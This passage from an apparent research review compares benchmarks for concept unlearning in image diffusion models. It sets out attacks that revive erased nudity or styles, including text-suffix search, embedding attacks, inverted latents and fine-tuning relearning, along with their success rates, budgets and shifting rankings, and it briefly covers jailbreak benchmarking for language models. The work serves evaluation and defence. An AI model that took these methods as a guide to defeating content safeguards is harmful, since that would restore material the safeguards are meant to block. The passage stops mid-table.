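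In reality p varies from prompt to prompt, and this slows the rise. If half the prompts have a 4% chance per try and the other half have none, the average is still 2%, but 40 tries break only 40% of the prompts. If one prompt in 50 always succeeds and the others never do, the ASR stays at 2% however many tries the attacker makes. The ASR after one try is therefore not enough to calculate the ASR after 40. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) addresses this problem for chatbots. It estimates the chance of success from the number of successes in a limited number of tries, then uses that estimate to predict the ASR for a larger number.

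Detector mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a detector wrongly finds nudity in 1% of harmless images, the chance of at least one mistake in 40 independent images is 33%. Images made from similar prompts with the same seed resemble one another, so the real figure is probably lower, but it can still be many times the error rate for a single image. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed how much the judge matters in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sampled 100 answers to each of a set of unchanged harmful requests to language models, and the ASR was 100% when the answers were judged by keywords and 50% when they were judged by a language model.

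Zhang and colleagues ran another control in which they left the text alone and changed the seed. For each prompt, they divided the number of successes by the number of seeds tried, then averaged these rates over all prompts to get 14.01%. For the other attacks, one success is enough to count the whole prompt. Because of this difference in scoring, the 14.01% doesn't show that new seeds made the model safer, even though it is lower than the rate with no attack.

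Counting the prompts in which at least one seed succeeded could have given any result from 14.01% to nearly 100%, depending on whether the successes fell on a few prompts or were spread over all of them. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) also counts failed images over 20 seeds per prompt, so its totals don't show how many prompts had at least one failure.

### More text does not always mean a stronger attack

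One would expect the ASR to rise with the number of tokens that the attacker may add. Zhang and colleagues tested lengths from three to nine tokens against ESD for nudity:

| Added tokens | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D, ASR in % | 70.42 | 71.13 | 69.71 | 70.42 | 71.13 | 65.49 | 73.24 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk, ASR in % | 71.13 | 73.24 | 76.05 | 74.65 | 71.13 | 73.94 | 74.65 |

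Neither attack's success rate rises steadily as more tokens are added. Zhang and colleagues suggest that very long additions make the optimisation harder. This is consistent with the lower-bound argument, which concerns the best text that exists within the budget. An attacker allowed up to nine tokens can always add only five, so a perfect search would never do worse with the larger allowance. When UnlearnDiffAtk falls from 76.05% at five tokens to 71.13% at seven, the search has become less successful and the model is no safer. An evaluator could get a tighter lower bound by running several lengths and counting a prompt as broken if any of them works, but each additional length would require another full run.

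How the attacks compare also depends on the length. The standard setting of five tokens is the best length for UnlearnDiffAtk and the second-worst for P4D. At seven tokens, the two attacks perform equally well.

The position of the added tokens matters about as much as their number. UnlearnDiffAtk has an ASR of 76.05% when five tokens are placed before the prompt and 66.90% when they are placed after it. Two benchmarks with the same five-token budget could therefore differ by about nine points because of token position alone.

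### The same budget can give very different scores

*Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also tests nudity removal using UnlearnDiffAtk with five tokens and 40 iterations. It reports an ASR of 3.70% for ESD, while Zhang and colleagues found 76.05%.

The two teams used different prompts and counted success differently. Zhang and colleagues had checked beforehand that the base model generated the concept for their prompts. Kim and colleagues chose I2P prompts with a nudity score above 50%, and they counted an image only if NudeNet gave one of four labels for exposed body parts a score above 0.75. In Kim and colleagues' test, even the base model, which has unlearned nothing, has an ASR of only 39.51% with the attack. This low score explains only part of the gap, because ESD's 3.70% is still less than a tenth of it. Attacking the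 base model as well at least shows readers how high the ASR could go.

In the same table, AdvUnlearn, a method that trains the model against attack prompts, has an ASR of 23.64% without an attack and 1.23% with one. The second figure can be lower because the two come from different tests. Kim and colleagues generated five images for each of 88 prompts to get the unattacked figure, and they selected a separate set of prompts for the attack. On the same prompts and seeds, an attack should never lower the ASR, because an attacker can always leave a prompt unchanged. On the UnlearnDiffAtk leaderboard, the ASR cannot fall under attack, because the post-attack figure includes every prompt that succeeded without one.

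### What an attack costs

On a single NVIDIA RTX A6000, a graphics card for workstations, UnlearnDiffAtk takes 26.29 minutes per prompt on average. For the nudity test this means

26.29 minutes × 142 prompts ≈ 3,733 minutes ≈ 62 GPU-hours

for each unlearning method. P4D takes 34.70 minutes per prompt, or about 82 GPU-hours for the same test. At the speeds that Zhang and colleagues report for the other tasks, the Van Gogh prompts add about 32 GPU-hours for UnlearnDiffAtk and the four objects together about 104. A method that enters all six tasks on the leaderboard therefore needs about 200 GPU-hours, or more than eight days on one card.

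This is why the test sets are so small. Attacking all 4,703 I2P prompts would take one GPU 86 days per method. Zhang and colleagues did run their larger violence and illegal-activity sets for their paper, which took roughly 330 and 320 GPU-hours per method. That much compute is manageable for a study of three methods but hard to sustain for a leaderboard that keeps adding new ones.

Attacks that do not use the unlearned model take far less time to run. On one A100 data-centre GPU, Mansi and colleagues measured running times of 114 minutes for P4D, 40 minutes for MMA-Diffusion and 0.07 minutes for Ring-A-Bell. An evaluator can also create the Ring-A-Bell prompts once and use them on every model, so testing another method only requires generating the images. HUB can therefore use 1,000 attack prompts per concept, while UnlearnDiffAtk uses 142 for nudity.

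Benchmarks can also reduce compute by shortening the attack. Eval-Learn's default settings for MMA-Diffusion use about 33 times less compute than those in the original paper. This makes sense for a library that people should be able to run on ordinary hardware, but the scores come from a much weaker search than a reader would expect from the attack's name.

### One budget or a curve?

Since the ASR depends on the budget, a benchmark could plot it at several budgets. Mansi and colleagues did this with SD-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that needs only a few denoising steps per image. They removed sexual content with ESD, UCE and TraSCE (which steers the model during generation), and attacked each model with MMA-Diffusion, P4D and Ring-A-Bell. They repeated the test with five random seeds at each budget.

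| Method | ASR at 100 queries | ASR at 10,000 queries | Highest ASR among the seeds at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| UCE | 0% | 65% | 80% |
| TraSCE | 0% | 60% | 80% |

At 100 queries, all three methods look perfectly safe, but at 10,000, ESD is far ahead of the other two. A leaderboard with a fixed budget of 100 queries would have missed this difference. None of the curves had levelled off by 10,000 queries, so we don't know where they would end. The spread between seeds also grew with the budget, and the five-point gap between UCE and TraSCE is too small to rank one above the other. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026), which tests a different attack in single runs, found a steady rise with more optimisation steps on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but an uneven one on the newer FLUX.1-dev.

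Curves of attack success against budget can cross, so the ranking can depend on the budget chosen. Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on language models reversed when they changed the number and arrangement of attempts. They recommend giving all attacks the same number of responses and reporting how failures accumulate over repeated attempts.

The choice of unit for the horizontal axis is less obvious. P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk both run for 40 steps, but P4D would complete about 30 in the time UnlearnDiffAtk takes for 40. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes a common unit for attacks on language models, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs), including those used by the attacked model, the gradient calculations, any helper model and the judge. If this unit were applied to image models, random text would probably trail UnlearnDiffAtk by less than the current 18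 points, because a random try needs no gradients and the random attacker would get more than 40 tries for the same amount of computation.

Mansi and colleagues conclude from their curves that attacks alone are not enough. They propose to complement them with an upper bound that holds with 99% confidence. Their procedure starts from prompts about the concept and shifts the prompts' embeddings in a direction associated with it. One classifier checks whether the shifted embeddings still express the concept, and another checks whether it appears in the images that the model generates from them. The bound is

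p_text + p_image + ε

where p_text is the share of shifted embeddings that no longer express the concept, which the procedure counts as possible failures to be on the safe side. p_image is the share of images that show the concept, and ε is a margin for sampling error and for the classifiers' mistakes. For violence in the unmodified SDXL-Turbo, another fast model, this gives 0.268 + 0.158 + 0.311 = 0.737. The true rate should then be at most 73.7%, and most of the margin comes from the classifiers' error rates.

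An attack's ASR can exceed this bound. Mansi and colleagues compared the two in 36 combinations of model, unlearning method and type of concept, and in four an attack scored higher than the bound. For styles removed from SD-Turbo with MACE, another unlearning method, P4D had an ASR of 50.2% and the bound was 42.7%. The bound limits an average over embeddings from one region around the concept, but an attacker looks for the worst text, which may lie outside that region. The statistics also assume independent samples, but the 138,156 text samples for each concept are variations on 600 prompts. The procedure is useful for estimating how often the concept returns for embeddings near its name.

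There are good reasons to keep one fixed budget on a leaderboard. Every method is then tested with the same search, and researchers can compare a new method with older ones without rerunning them. The maintainers can also predict how much compute each entry will need. Repeating the nudity test with 400 steps per prompt would increase the compute from about 62 to about 620 GPU-hours per method. With several budgets, the maintainers would also have to decide which one determines the rank.

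However, part of the curve requires no extra compute. If the attack checks an image at every step, the maintainers only have to record the step at which each prompt first succeeds, and one run then gives the ASR for every budget from one step to 40. To measure larger budgets, they could continue the attack on only the prompts that have not yet succeeded. For ESD and nudity, 34 prompts remain, and running them from 40 to 400 steps at the same speed would take about 134 GPU-hours. The extension would take the most compute for the methods with the lowest ASR, because more of their prompts remain.

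## Does a low score carry over to other attacks and other models?

The UnlearnDiffAtk leaderboard tests every method with one attack on one base model. A developer who uses it to choose a method has to expect other attacks and probably wants to protect a newer model. In several papers from 2026, researchers tested the same unlearning methods with more than one attack or on more than one model, and the methods' ranking often changed.

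### Three attacks on the same methods

*BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) compares seven methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, including the paper's own, also called BARRIER. It uses two text attacks, the white-box UnlearnDiffAtk and the black-box Ring-A-Bell. A third attack, CCE (Circumventing Concept Erasure), uses pictures of the concept to learn a new embedding that need not match any word.

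| Method | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | Ring-A-Bell | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 74.73 | 90.27 | 90.52 | 94.73 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05 | 3.40 | 0.00 | 66.31 |
| STEREO | 1.05 | 4.21 | 2.10 | 4.21 |
| BARRIER | 3.15 | 37.89 | 16.84 | 13.68 |
| MACE | 6.31 | 41.93 | 5.26 | 66.31 |
| ESD | 3.15 | 43.15 | 35.79 | 86.31 |
| RECE | 4.21 | 53.08 | 9.47 | 46.31 |
| UCE | 20.00 | 70.52 | 35.78 | 70.52 |

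All figures are ASRs in percent.

AdvUnlearn has the lowest ASR under both text attacks, but under CCE it produces nudity for two thirds of the prompts and ties with MACE for fourth place. STEREO's ASR is at most 4.21% under all three attacks. Six of the 21 pairs of methods change order between UnlearnDiffAtk and CCE, and one becomes a tie. For example, ESD's ASR is 27 points lower than UCE's under UnlearnDiffAtk but 16 points higher under CCE.

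AdvUnlearn's 0.81-point lead over STEREO under UnlearnDiffAtk is too small to matter. Most of the percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 95, and on that scale the gap is less than one prompt (about 1.05 points).

### Training against the measuring attack

AdvUnlearn's results make sense given how it works. ESD trains the model on the concept's name. AdvUnlearn first searches for an altered prompt that makes the unlearned model respond as the base model would respond to the concept, and then trains on that prompt instead. It repeats the search as the model changes. In simplified form, it looks for weights θ that achieve

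min over θ of [ max over a in A of R(θ, a) ]

Here A is the set of altered prompts that the search may try, and R measures how much the concept comes back under the alteration a. Training reduces the worst result within A but gives no guarantee outside it. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes A as containing variants close to the original prompt. UnlearnDiffAtk searches for similar variants, but CCE can choose an embedding far from any of them.

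The defence AdvUnlearn and the attack UnlearnDiffAtk share seven authors, out of nine and eight respectively, according to the bibliography of *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026). A leaderboard that measures with UnlearnDiffAtk therefore favours AdvUnlearn, even if everyone involved acted in good faith.

Adversarial training is a legitimate technique, since real attackers use published attacks and developers should train against them. AdvUnlearn's 0.00% under Ring-A-Bell also suggests that its protection extends to a text attack that works quite differently. A low score on the board is good evidence that a model resists UnlearnDiffAtk and similar attacks, but weak evidence that it resists attacks in general.

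STEREO's low score under CCE needs the same caution, because STEREO was designed to resist attacks like CCE. It first searches for embeddings that revive the concept and then uses them to guide the erasure. In this table, STEREO also resists text attacks, while AdvUnlearn resists text attacks but not embedding attacks. One plausible reason is that STEREO defends against a larger set of inputs, since every token has an embedding but most possible embeddings belong to no token.

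STEREO resists some attacks much better than others. Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 14.08% for it under UnlearnDiffAtk, 7.04% under Ring-A-Bell and 45.77% under P4D. UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D are both white-box text attacks, so a method's resistance can differ widely even between similar attacks.

Chatthee and colleagues found another reversal when they compared STEREO with DUO, which trains the model on preferences between images. STEREO's ASR was much lower than DUO's under UnlearnDiffAtk (8% against 47%) but slightly higher under CCE (4% against 1%). Their own method had an ASR of 83% under UnlearnDiffAtk and 20% under CCE, so attacks on embeddings, such as CCE, are not always the harder test.

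A leaderboard could reduce this problem by ranking methods by their worst result under several attacks. In the table from Miksa and colleagues, STEREO would come first with 4.21%, followed by BARRIER with 37.89% and RECE with 53.08%. AdvUnlearn would drop to joint fourth. The maintainers could also add an attack and keep it private until the test, so that nobody can train against it.

### One attack, four sets of results

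Rankings can change even when the attack has the same name. Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, also ran UnlearnDiffAtk on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity removed. Their results and those of the three other teams overlap for several methods:

| Team | ESD | UCE | MACE | AdvUnlearn | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
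| Miksa and colleagues | 43.15 | 70.52 | 41.93 | 3.40 | 4.21 |
| Li and colleagues | 73.24 | 79.58 | – | 64.79 | 14.08 |
| Chatthee and colleagues | 92 | 92 | 92 | – | 8 |
| Lee and colleagues | 74.65 | 35.21 | 41.03 | – | – |

AdvUnlearn's attack success rate is 3.40% in one paper and 64.79% in another. Much of the gap may arise because Li and colleagues applied every method to the denoising network to make the comparison even, whereas AdvUnlearn's developers favour changing the text encoder.

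Two teams found UCE worse than ESD, one found them level, and one found UCE 39 points better. These differences are more likely to come from how the teams configured UCE, for instance which words they gave it to remove, than from how they counted nude images. Lee and colleagues count an image as nude when its NudeNet score exceeds 0.45, and other teams use other rules, but changing the threshold would usually move both methods' results in the same direction.

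### Fresh attacks and reused prompts

UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D normally search for new adversarial prompts on each unlearned model. With Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, testers can instead reuse one list of prompts on every model. This gives every unlearning method the same test, but the prompts aren't adapted to each model, so a method may do well just because the prompts miss its weak points.

Lee and colleagues' results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 show how large the difference can be. The Ring-A-Bell column uses the first of their three prompt sets.

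| Method | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk, fresh search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 95.79 | 67.90 | 78.17 |
| ESD | 78.95 | 57.40 | 74.65 |
| UCE | 6.32 | 11.60 | 35.21 |
| Diff-QuickFix | 6.32 | 21.20 | 53.52 |
| MACE | 3.16 | 1.60 | 41.03 |
| RECE | 1.05 | 0.40 | 21.83 |

MACE has near-perfect scores in the first two columns, but UnlearnDiffAtk, which runs a fresh search, brings nudity back for 41% of prompts. UCE and Diff-QuickFix, which edits a single layer of the text encoder, have the same ASR under Ring-A-Bell but differ by 18 points under UnlearnDiffAtk. The three tests start from different prompts, so the columns are not strictly comparable. However, the base model's ASR is lower under UnlearnDiffAtk than under Ring-A-Bell, so easier starting prompts cannot explain why UnlearnDiffAtk succeeds more often on UCE, MACE and RECE.

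Some papers also reuse prompts from an attack that normally searches for new prompts for each model. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested SDXL-Turbo, a model that generates an image in one to four steps, with prompts that UnlearnDiffAtk had optimised on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their tables label this test "UnlearnDiffAtk", although the attack never used SDXL-Turbo's weights.

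The paper compares UCE with SAEUron, which steers the model during generation. For ordinary prompts, it reports the forgetting success rate. This is the share of images in which the detector does not find the concept, so higher is better. The figures are averages over the concepts nudity, Van Gogh, churches and parachutes.

| Method | Forgetting success, one step | Forgetting success, four steps | ASR with reused prompts, four steps |
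|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 41.48% | 31.70% | 17.85% |
| SAEUron | 43.68% | 22.86% | 25.01% |

SAEUron is slightly ahead of UCE on ordinary prompts with one step, but UCE is ahead under attack. The attack used four steps, and with four steps UCE already leads on ordinary prompts. So on average, the order changes with the number of steps, and the attack doesn't change it further. Xiahou and colleagues, however, see the inconsistency as a sign that the attack prompts transfer poorly between models.

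The attack reverses the order of UCE and SAEUron only for nudity. At four steps, UCE has the higher forgetting success rate on ordinary prompts (30.56% against 24.80%). With the reused attack prompts, SAEUron has the lower ASR (18.11% against 30.44%).

The reused prompts are also a weak test of SDXL-Turbo, because they produce nudity in only 36.61% of cases on the unmodified model. Averaged over the four concepts, the ASR is 31.06% for the unmodified model and 31.28% with ESD, so ESD appears to give no protection. For Van Gogh, ESD's ASR of 26.34% is almost twice that of the unmodified model. Xiahou and colleagues call for attack benchmarks designed for SDXL-Turbo.

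### Inputs other than text

For M-ErasureBench, Weng and colleagues tested ESD, UCE and Receler, which uses adversarial training. The inputs were text, learned embeddings and inverted latents (starting noise calculated backwards from a picture). The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector found the supposedly erased object.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
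| Ring-A-Bell text | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the unlearned model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Embedding learned on a substitute model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Inverted latent from the unlearned model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Inverted latent from a substitute model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |

The base model draws the object in 96.1% of cases with ordinary text and 95.0% with Ring-A-Bell. Receler's adversarial training works well against text attacks, but the rate at which Receler draws the object rises to 56.0% when an attacker with access to its weights learns an embedding, and to 94.4% with an inverted latent.

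When the attacker learns embeddings on a substitute model instead of the target model, the rates for all three methods fall by more than 40 points. Weng and colleagues partly made up for this drop by adding slight noise to the reference pictures before learning the embedding. This raised ESD's rate from 41.2% to 74.0% and UCE's from 35.7% to 54.2%, but barely changed Receler's.

Inverted latents from a substitute model reverse part of the ranking. UCE does better than ESD on ordinary text but 38 points worse against this attack, probably because it edits only the matrices through which text enters the network. An empty prompt contains no concept for the edit to redirect, so the network behaves much like the base model. Naming the object in the prompt makes the attack less successful, because the name triggers the erasure. Even so, the object appears in more than half the images when the attacker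 can invert the picture on the unlearned model.

Only the first two rows are relevant to a text-only service, because its users cannot supply a latent or an embedding. The rates for airplanes and frogs may not hold for nudity or violence.

### Has the concept gone, or is it only harder to reach?

Researchers disagree about whether a low ASR means that unlearning has removed the model's ability to draw the concept or only blocked the usual routes to it. Weng and colleagues take the second view, concluding that current methods mostly break the link between words and pictures. They also cite George and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning an unlearned model on a few samples can revive the concept.

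Relearning of this kind changes the model's weights, unlike the attacks in the benchmarks described so far. Its budget would be the number of training pictures and training steps. It requires access to the weights, so it is a concern mainly for models that anyone can download.

Probing looks for traces of the concept without retraining the model. Chatthee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lu and colleagues, who probed erased models and found that many retained traces of the concept. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, used a probe that Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2024. Halfway through denoising, the tester inserts a partly noised latent that contains information about the concept. The unlearned model then finishes the picture, and the tester checks whether the concept appears.

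Deng and colleagues applied the probe to SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.x, after unlearning methods had been used to remove nudity. Eight earlier methods had Concept Retrieval Scores between 0.11 and 0.22, where higher values mean more thorough removal. AdvUnlearn scored lowest, just below ESD's 0.13. But AdvUnlearn did better than ESD on the Concept Confidence Score, where lower is better, with 0.72 against 0.87. Whether AdvUnlearn's adversarial training removed more of the concept than ESD therefore depends on the measure.

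According to Deng and colleagues, the cause is which part of the model these methods change. Many change only the text encoder or the matrices that bring text into the cross-attention layers. Those matrices hold 2.23% of the denoising network's parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27% in SDXL. The rest of the network can still complete a picture once the concept is partly there.

One objection to this probe is that denoising networks are trained to complete partly noised pictures. The latent already contains some of the concept, and a model might finish the picture from general knowledge of shapes and skin. The natural control is a model trained from scratch without the concept, which Miksa and colleagues call the gold standard for unlearning. If that model also finished the picture, the probe would be measuring a general ability to complete pictures. But for Stable Diffusion, this control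 would require training the whole model again.

Deng and colleagues' own method, AVCE, scores 0.79 on the same test and still produces images of reasonable quality, so a working model can pass. However, AVCE uses the audit's signal during training, which gives it the same kind of advantage that AdvUnlearn has on the UnlearnDiffAtk board. Its low ASRs of 11.8–14.6% under three text attacks are more independent evidence. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions rest on one auditing protocol and those three attacks.

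Xiahou and colleagues looked inside the network in another way. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the model's internal activity down into features that people can often recognise. For each concept they listed the 20 most active features before and after unlearning and calculated a Feature Overlap score:

FO = [(1 − r_c) + r_other] ÷ 2

Here r_c is the share of those features that stay the same for prompts with the concept, and r_other is the share for other prompts. A perfect score is 1. A model scores 0.5 if it is untouched, because both shares are 1, or if unlearning has completely scrambled it, because both are 0. A score near 0.5 is therefore ambiguous without the two shares.

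This internal score produces a different order from the attack test on SDXL-Turbo:

| Method | FO score, higher is better | ASR with reused prompts, lower is better |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptACP | 0.90 | 12.88% |
| ESD | 0.76 | 31.28% |
| ConceptPrune | 0.58 | 8.32% |
| UCE | 0.57 | 17.85% |

ESD comes second on the internal score and last under attack. ConceptPrune, which sets selected neurons to zero, has the lowest ASR but an FO score close to that of an unmodified model. Xiahou and colleagues found that it had disturbed many features for unrelated prompts. They also warn that the score may favour methods built with sparse autoencoders. Their own method, ConceptACP, is one of these and leads the table.

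Some failures may reflect incomplete coverage of the concept. Li and colleagues observed that ESD, trained on the word "nudity", changed the model's response to "naked" considerably but its response to "sexual" and "erotic" much less. They gave ESD a new training target, found by a search, near the centre of this group of words. ESD's ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk fell from 76.05% to 26.06%, and the same change reduced AdvUnlearn's from 64.79% to 5.63%. Both models became much harder to attack through text, but a failed text attack doesn't show that a model has lost the ability to draw nudity.

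Suppressing a concept without removing it may be enough for a service that accepts only text, as long as persistent users cannot bring it back through prompts. A company that publishes the weights needs stronger evidence, including tests of whether fine-tuning restores the concept.

### From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to newer models

Newer models differ from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in ways that affect unlearning. ESD usually relies on training signals from many denoising steps, but SDXL-Turbo needs very few. With one-step generation, Xiahou and colleagues found an average forgetting success rate of 17.20% for ESD, slightly below the 17.80% of the unmodified model. Flux encodes prompts with T5 as well as CLIP, and it lacks the separate cross-attention layers that UCE edits in Stable Diffusion. Researchers therefore have to decide which parts of Flux to change before applying these methods.

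Rankings change even when the step count stays high. Xiahou and colleagues also tested five methods with ordinary prompts, using 50 steps on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 30 on SDXL. SAEUron fell from first place to fourth, and ConceptPrune rose from last to second. Both methods produced badly damaged images when they scored high. For churches, one of the objects on the UnlearnDiffAtk board, ESD's success rate fell from 60% to 2% and UCE's from 62% to 2%.

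AdvUnlearn and STEREO did very well against text attacks in the first table, but they also look much weaker on SDXL. Deng and colleagues measured ASRs for nudity of 66.3–78.5% for AdvUnlearn, 64.7–77.1% for STEREO and 81.3–89.4% for ESD under Ring-A-Bell, UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D. Both methods still beat ESD, but by a much smaller margin. Deng and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method, and a team that tuned AdvUnlearn or STEREO for SDXL might get better results.

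Lee and colleagues compared Flux.1-dev, a model from 2024, with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the same set of Ring-A-Bell prompts on both.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Flux.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 95.79% | 88.42% |
| HiRM-R | 0.00% | 37.89% |
| UCE | 6.32% | 65.26% |
| Diff-QuickFix | 6.32% | 57.89% |
| CA | 52.63% | 11.58% |
| ESD | 78.95% | 41.05% |

CA, which fine-tunes the model to replace a concept with a more general one, moves from fourth place to first, and UCE moves from joint second to last. The prompts still work on the unmodified Flux, so poor transfer does not explain the changes. HiRM-R, the method Lee and colleagues propose, changes only the CLIP text encoder. Its result is weaker on Flux, as one would expect if the concept can still enter through T5.

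Results from Miksa and colleagues suggest the opposite for UCE. They counted NudeNet detections in images generated from the I2P prompts without an attack, and the table shows the remaining detections as a share of the base model's count.

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Flux.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| BARRIER | 2% | 28% |
| MACE | 15% | 42% |
| ESD (ESD-u on Stable Diffusion) | 17% | 84% |
| UCE | 24% | 29% |

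Here UCE is the weakest of the four on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but almost level with the best on Flux. The different test only partly explains this. On Flux, UCE's CLIP score is 24.56 in this paper, well below the base model's 30.87, while Lee and colleagues found practically no change. The two teams seem to have applied UCE to Flux at very different strengths and so produced very different models.

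A developer who wants to protect a newer model therefore has to test the adapted version itself, and combining methods may be worth trying. When Lee and colleagues combined HiRM-R with ESD on Flux, the ASR under Ring-A-Bell was 12.63%, down from 37.89% for HiRM-R alone and 41.05% for ESD alone. Adding HiRM-R to CA lowered the ASR from 11.58% to 3.16% under Ring-A-Bell but raised it from 3.20% to 4.40% under MMA-Diffusion.

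## What do fixed prompts and fixed seeds leave out?

The ranking of the methods can change with the attack and the base model. It can also change with the prompts, even without an attack.

Most benchmarks publish a list of prompts with one seed for each, so anyone can repeat the test and every method starts from the same text and noise. Zhang and colleagues, for example, compare images that different models made from the same prompt and seed. Only a paired test like this can show whether two methods that each fail on 30 of 142 prompts fail on the same 30 or on 60 different ones. Pairing also removes some chance from the comparison, since neither method gets an easier list.

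A developer would like to know the failure rate F over everything users might do:

F = average of y(x, s) over all prompts x and all seeds s

Here y(x, s) is 1 if the concept appears in the image for prompt x and seed s, and 0 if it does not. A benchmark with n prompts calculates

F̂ = (1/n) Σ y(xᵢ, sᵢ)

with one seed sᵢ for each prompt xᵢ. For this average, the prompts are a bigger problem than the seeds. A user's program draws its noise from the same distribution as the benchmark's program, so one seed per prompt gives a fair sample of the noise, though a small one. Nobody knows the distribution of prompts that users will write. A list reflects wherever its designers found their prompts, and a longer list from the same place has the same bias.

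### I2P rarely brings out nudity

Few of I2P's 4,703 prompts lead to nudity. According to figures that Moon and colleagues cite from the dataset's paper, NudeNet gave only 2.8% of the images a nudity probability above 50%, and Q16 classified 37.2% as inappropriate. With one image per prompt, 2.8% is about 130 images. A model that has unlearned nothing would therefore have an ASR of about 3% for nudity on the full list, which looks safe.

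Papers that run the whole list of prompts often report the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet finds instead of a rate. Miksa and colleagues and *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2026) both use a baseline of 743 detections for Stable Diffusion 1.4. In Pham and colleagues' breakdown, bellies (170), armpits (148) and feet (63) make up more than half of the total. Kim and colleagues leave out these three categories, use a stricter threshold, and count 209 detections for the same model and prompts.

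Moon and colleagues compared I2P with the prompts that a language model wrote for HUB. The table shows the percentage of images that Q16 classified as unsafe.

| Method | I2P prompts | HUB prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.9 | 64.7 |
| SLD | 16.0 | 33.9 |
| Receler | 17.3 | 27.2 |
| ESD | 18.9 | 34.3 |
| CA | 25.4 | 43.8 |
| SA (Selective Amnesia) | 25.7 | 32.7 |
| MACE | 27.4 | 34.4 |
| UCE | 35.6 | 60.3 |

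HUB's prompts produce unsafe content in the base model almost twice as often as I2P's, and they change the methods' ranking. SA moves from fifth place on I2P to second on HUB. SLD, ESD and MACE are up to 11 points apart on I2P but within half a point of each other on HUB. UCE looks slightly worse than no unlearning on I2P and slightly better on HUB.

The wording may not explain all of this. I2P includes hate and harassment, while HUB has only three NSFW concepts, so a method that removes HUB's concepts may not have targeted everything I2P covers.

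I2P's low rate is a fault only for some purposes. Its prompts come from real users, and many don't mention the harmful content, so they suit measuring how often people get such images without asking. HUB's prompts are written to describe NSFW scenes. They are closer to what someone who wants such an image would type, which makes them the harder test of whether the concept has been removed.

### Which prompts a paper keeps

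Because so much of I2P is harmless, researchers usually filter it before testing for nudity. Zhang and colleagues kept 142 prompts. Kim and colleagues kept 88 for the test without an attack and report 95 for the test with one.

Filtering the prompts changes the scale of the results. A model that fails on 30 prompts has an ASR of 21% on a filtered list of 142, but its ASR on the full list would be 0.6% if none of the other prompts brought nudity back.

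Keeping only the prompts on which the base model produces nudity makes sense, because the others can't show whether unlearning removed it. But the filtered list misses new failures, on prompts where only the unlearned model produces nudity. UCE must have had some of these on I2P, since it produced more flagged images than the base model.

The choice of prompt list might also seem to explain why AdvUnlearn's results under UnlearnDiffAtk differ so much. The leaderboard lists its attack success rate for nudity as 21.13%, or 30 of 142 prompts. Miksa and colleagues report 3.40%, in a test that appears to use 95 prompts.

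| | Zhang and colleagues' test and leaderboard | Miksa and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P prompts for nudity | 142 | Apparently 95 | 95 stated, but the scores fit 81 |
| Base model under attack | Draws nudity even without an attack | 90.27% | 39.51% |
| ESD | 76.05% | 43.15% | 3.70% |
| AdvUnlearn | 21.13% | 3.40% | 1.23% |

Kim and colleagues' scores in this test are all multiples of 1/81, so AdvUnlearn's 1.23% is a single prompt.

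The last two columns show that the number of prompts is not the main cause. Both tests seem to start from about 95 I2P prompts, yet the unmodified model's ASR differs by 51 points between them. Kim and colleagues' strict rule for counting an image as nude probably matters more.

The version of AdvUnlearn tested could also matter. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2024), which introduced the method, found that changing the text encoder makes a model more robust than changing the denoising network.

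If the 95 prompts all belonged to the 142 and nothing else differed, AdvUnlearn would fail on about three of the 95 (3%) and 27 of the remaining 47 (57%). That split is unlikely, particularly if researchers picked the 95 for their high nudity scores. ESD's ASR is also lower in the second column than in the first, which suggests that something in the set-up makes attacks succeed less often against every method.

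A direct test would be to attack one copy of AdvUnlearn on both prompt lists and score the results with the same detector. At 26 minutes per prompt, a separate list of 95 prompts would take about 42 GPU-hours. Until someone runs this test, we can't tell how much of the gap between 21.13% and 3.40% comes from the prompts.

### Names, descriptions and translations

Many unlearning methods start from the concept's name, and many tests use it too. Wei and colleagues tested prompts that describe the concept without naming it, generating 30 images per prompt. The table gives the percentage of images that still show the concept, calculated from the study's erasure scores for methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

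| Method | Objects, name | Objects, long description | NSFW, name | NSFW, long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
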